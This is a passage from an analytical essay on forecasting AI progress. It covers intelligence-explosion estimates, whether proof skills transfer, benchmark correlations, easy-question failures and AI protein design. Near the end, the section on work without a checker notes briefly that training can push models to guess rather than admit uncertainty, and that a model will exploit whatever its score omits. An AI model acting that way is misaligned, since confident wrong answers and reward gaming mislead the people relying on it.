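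Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the study by Ho and colleagues, expects a longer wait. In a conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which Patel published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He has moved toward Patel's view since an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in which he expected full automation in 2045 or later and considered an intelligence explosion implausible.

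Patel and Erdil disagree about what would happen if AI took over the research while computing power and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Patel expects a huge number of tireless AI researchers to keep finding improvements. Erdil doubts that this would continue through many tenfold gains.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expresses the question as a ratio, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In a simple version, each doubling of efficiency doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling is harder to find. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is ½, they take 12, 24 and 48 months.

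That calculation assumes that more thinking is enough to speed up research. Gundlach and colleagues found two reasons why limited computing might hold research back. Some ideas save much more computing at large scale, so a company with fixed computing gets less from them. Researchers may also fail to recognize such ideas in small tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case where capability equals computing (T) multiplied by algorithm quality (A), but raising A above T adds nothing. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 200 has no effect.

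Davidson replies that companies probably compare new algorithms with ones only a year or so old, so growth in computing inflates the measured gain only a little. In his invented example, a gain that looks like 3.3 times would be 2.5 times with computing held fixed. On a log scale, this difference lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 2 would fall to about 1.5, which still implies an explosion, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, which implies a slowdown.

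Theorems play a minor part in both forecasts. If Patel is right, the search skills behind recent proofs matter far more than the proofs, provided those skills carry over to other work. A prover would help most, if Erdil is right, by replacing compute-intensive experiments, as muP already does for learning rates. A theory that predicted from small runs which ideas would work at full scale would ease the shortage of computing that Erdil considers decisive.

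### What would show that theory had become the limiting input

An input limits progress if adding more of it alone speeds progress up. A company could test which inputs limit AI research by comparing three similar teams. One would continue as before, another would get twice the computing for experiments, and the third would get unlimited use of a superhuman prover. After six months, the company would train a network with each team's methods, using the same data and amount of computing, and compare the results. If the team with the prover improved its methods much more than the team with extra computing, theory would be the scarcer input. All three teams would need the same AI help with coding, since a prover that also programs well could help its team without proving anything useful. No company has published a comparison like this.

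Successful predictions would be evidence too. Before a large training run, theorists could derive the best settings, or how much a new design would save at full size, and publish the result. One correct prediction might be luck, but several in a row on untried designs would show that theory was replacing experiments.

Lambert (2026) argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that as AI makes engineering and experiments easier, good ideas become more valuable compared with good execution. That could make theory more valuable, since it is one source of ideas, though guesswork has supplied more of them so far. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. If OpenAI publishes the methods, outsiders could check whether anyone derived them mathematically before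 trying them.

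## Testing whether skill at proof carries over to other work

A theorem with no practical use can still be important if the system that proved it has other skills. Claude, which proved the Riemann hypothesis, is a general model that also writes software and attacks ciphers. On this view, the proof matters mostly as a sign of what else the model can do, and judging leverage theorem by theorem misses that.

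The objection applies to some provers more than others. Suppose a company owns a narrow prover, which takes a statement in Lean and returns a proof or nothing. The company still needs mathematicians to choose the statements, programmers to turn theorems into software, and managers to plan how to use the software and persuade customers to buy it. A general model can do some of that work. Claude did so when it helped factor RSA-896, which took no new mathematics but did take programming that a Lean-only system could not have done.

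GPT-6 Astra has a similarly wide range. OpenAI reports that it set records in mathematics and science, operates specialist scientific software, and meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These skills improved together, but one may not have caused the others, since OpenAI trains its models on all kinds of material.

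### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can check whether mathematical training helps elsewhere by training a model only on mathematics and then testing it on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They started from the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and trained copies of it on the same problems using different methods.

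One copy learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, after the researchers removed those with wrong final answers. Another copy learned by trial and error, guided only by the correct final answers.

| Average score on four tests of each kind | Before training | After imitation | After trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
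| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The study prints 60.0 for the trial-and-error average in the second row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both methods nearly doubled the mathematics score, but imitation more than halved the score in the last row, which covers skills such as conversation and common sense. On a test of following instructions, the score of the copy trained by imitation fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the other copy scored 70.0.

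The second row probably exaggerates the transfer. On one planning test, the raw model scored 10.7 and every trained copy scored at least 65. Raw models often fail to answer in the expected format, so some of that increase may come from learning the format rather than learning to plan. Excluding that test, the copy trained by trial and error gained 9.5 points and the copy trained by imitation gained 0.9. The larger gain is still about a third of the 26 points gained in mathematics.

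Huan and colleagues think imitation does more damage because it changes the model more. Training by trial and error most changed the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also changed its use of many words unrelated to the problem. Their measurements inside the network fit this explanation less well. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the two copies' internal signals had shifted by almost the same amount, although their scores differed by 32 points.

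They also tested more than 20 publicly available models and found much the same pattern, though those models differ in other ways. The results give some reason to expect transfer, because the leading provers also learn largely by trial and error. But the model they trained was small and answered in ordinary language. Training a system to produce only Lean would do nothing to preserve its other skills.

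### A common factor in benchmark scores

Companies train their leading general models on more than mathematics, so it also matters which skills occur together in finished models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed scores on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, treating each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated. Among the 96 entries with all 12 scores, a single underlying number for each entry accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

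Other researchers have found the same thing with different data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to one factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90%, but for only 19 models on five benchmarks.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. The research group Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Most of the pattern remained when Zhu removed the effect of release date, though the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

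The four work benchmarks did not form a separate group. Zhu could predict scores on them better with three factors than with one, but the improvement was only about 3.7% of the variance, and it reversed under some prediction methods. This is fairly good evidence that models that do well on academic tests also do well on tests of office work. It is weaker evidence that they do well at office work itself, and the benchmarks do not directly test persuasion.

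Even a strong correlation leaves a lot of room for error in a forecast about one model. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. If we treat 0.68 as an ordinary correlation between normally distributed scores, the best forecast for a model two standard deviations above average in mathematics is 1.36 standard deviations above average in another category, but the 95% range runs from slightly below average to 2.8 above.

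A correlation also doesn't show whether any model can do the other work well enough. If three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 9, 8 and 7 in reading dials, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but none of the models can read dials. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.952 between general ability and the main factor in 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world. This shows that models with more general ability tend to rank higher on that factor, but even the top models may still be unable to do a warehouse job.

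Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second factor, much smaller than general capability, that distinguishes models that are good at multi-step computer tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this profile as common among Claude models.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

Benchmarks for leading models mostly contain hard questions, so failures on simple ones are easy to overlook. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. For example, models must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google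 DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, while one weaker model scored 18.6%.

These figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The causes of the mistakes are more informative than their frequency. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text. The exam is therefore a good reason to doubt a model that has to watch a laboratory bench, but not one that works on a cipher or a contract.

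A prover can fail often and still succeed, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. If each attempt at a theorem has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts will produce a proof 99.3% of the time. But if an agent has to carry out a 500-step plan, gets each step right 99% of the time, and has no way to catch its mistakes, it will finish without an error only 0.7% of the time. A model can therefore be superhuman at proof and still unfit to run a long operation on its own, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes.

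### Protein designs that needed a laboratory

Laboratory experiments can also check answers, but they are slow and cost money. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026) that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. People had mostly used specialized biology models for this work.

In the first experiment, described in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), the researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that designed the shapes of small proteins, and a specialized model, SolubleMPNN, supplied the amino acid sequence for each shape. Other specialized models picked the most promising candidates, and OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of them. Thirty-five (10.9%) showed signs of binding to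 their targets.

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

A prover that outputs only Lean could not have started on this task. A general model got results on all five targets, though it did not beat specialized programs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported a success rate of 19%. The comparison is rough because the targets and tests may differ. On a benchmark that scores designs by computer, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's, but those designs have not yet been tested in a laboratory.

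All 322 candidates had passed the computer screening, so only laboratory tests could identify the 287 that did not bind. If every new design had the same 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would find at least one binder about 90% of the time, so a low success rate is tolerable when tests are affordable. GPT-6.2 also wrote new sequences for existing small proteins, of which 75 of 88 worked against one target and 8 of 59 against another. But a drug must do more than bind, and 羅 notes that nobody has yet established whether these proteins are stable, attach only to their targets, or have the intended biological effect.

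### Work without a checker

Much of the work that brings power has no quick test. A government that chooses an alliance may wait ten years for the result, and it never learns what the alternative would have brought. Such decisions provide neither the many attempts nor the score for each attempt that training by trial and error needs.

Practice on checkable problems may teach a model to guess when it should say "I don't know." Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so training will favor guessing. But a wrong answer can do harm, as a wrong diagnosis does. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.9 points on average. A developer can add this penalty during training but has to decide how large it should be, which is often the hardest question in real decisions.

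The usual reply is that developers keep finding checkable substitutes. They can test whether a program works or a protein binds, and the professional tasks in Zhu's benchmarks have scores. Huan and colleagues' experiment offers some support, because the copy trained only on mathematics marked right or wrong also improved on common-sense questions about time, from 67.7 to 74.0, and on a test of spotting made-up information.

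Every substitute leaves something out, as the unfinished tests on the proteins show, and a model in training will exploit whatever its score omits. The reply is convincing for work that people repeat often and that gives results quickly, including most programming and much laboratory research. It is mostly speculative for rare decisions with large, delayed effects. A general model may still make these decisions well because of what it has read, but mathematical results are weak evidence of that.

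### What a forecaster can infer

When a general model proves a famous theorem, a forecaster should raise the estimate of its ability in programming and other technical work done in text. The size of the increase depends on what the forecaster already knows about the model. Suppose the forecaster starts by giving a new model a 50% chance of being far ahead of its rivals at software work. If a model that is far ahead would produce such a proof 60% of the time and any other model 20% of the time, the proof raises that chance to 75%. If the developer has already published results from good software tests, the proof should change the estimate much less.

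OpenAI used 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes result, so the proof is better evidence of what a company with a great deal of computing power can do than of what one customer can do with one copy of the model. The model may also be unreleased. For vision, persuasion and long unsupervised plans, a direct test is better evidence of ability than any theorem.

A narrow prover's success helps predict how it will do on other statements that can be written in Lean, but very little else. The benchmark correlations don't apply to it, because most of the tests can't be run on it. Its owner evidently has the staff and computers to train a strong system wherever answers can be checked automatically. The owner can also connect the prover to a general model, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof and Gemini, and the combination then needs to be judged as a general system.

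Without such a partner, a narrow prover's power depends on the organization using it, so an intelligence agency might gain more from one than a small company would from a much more versatile model.
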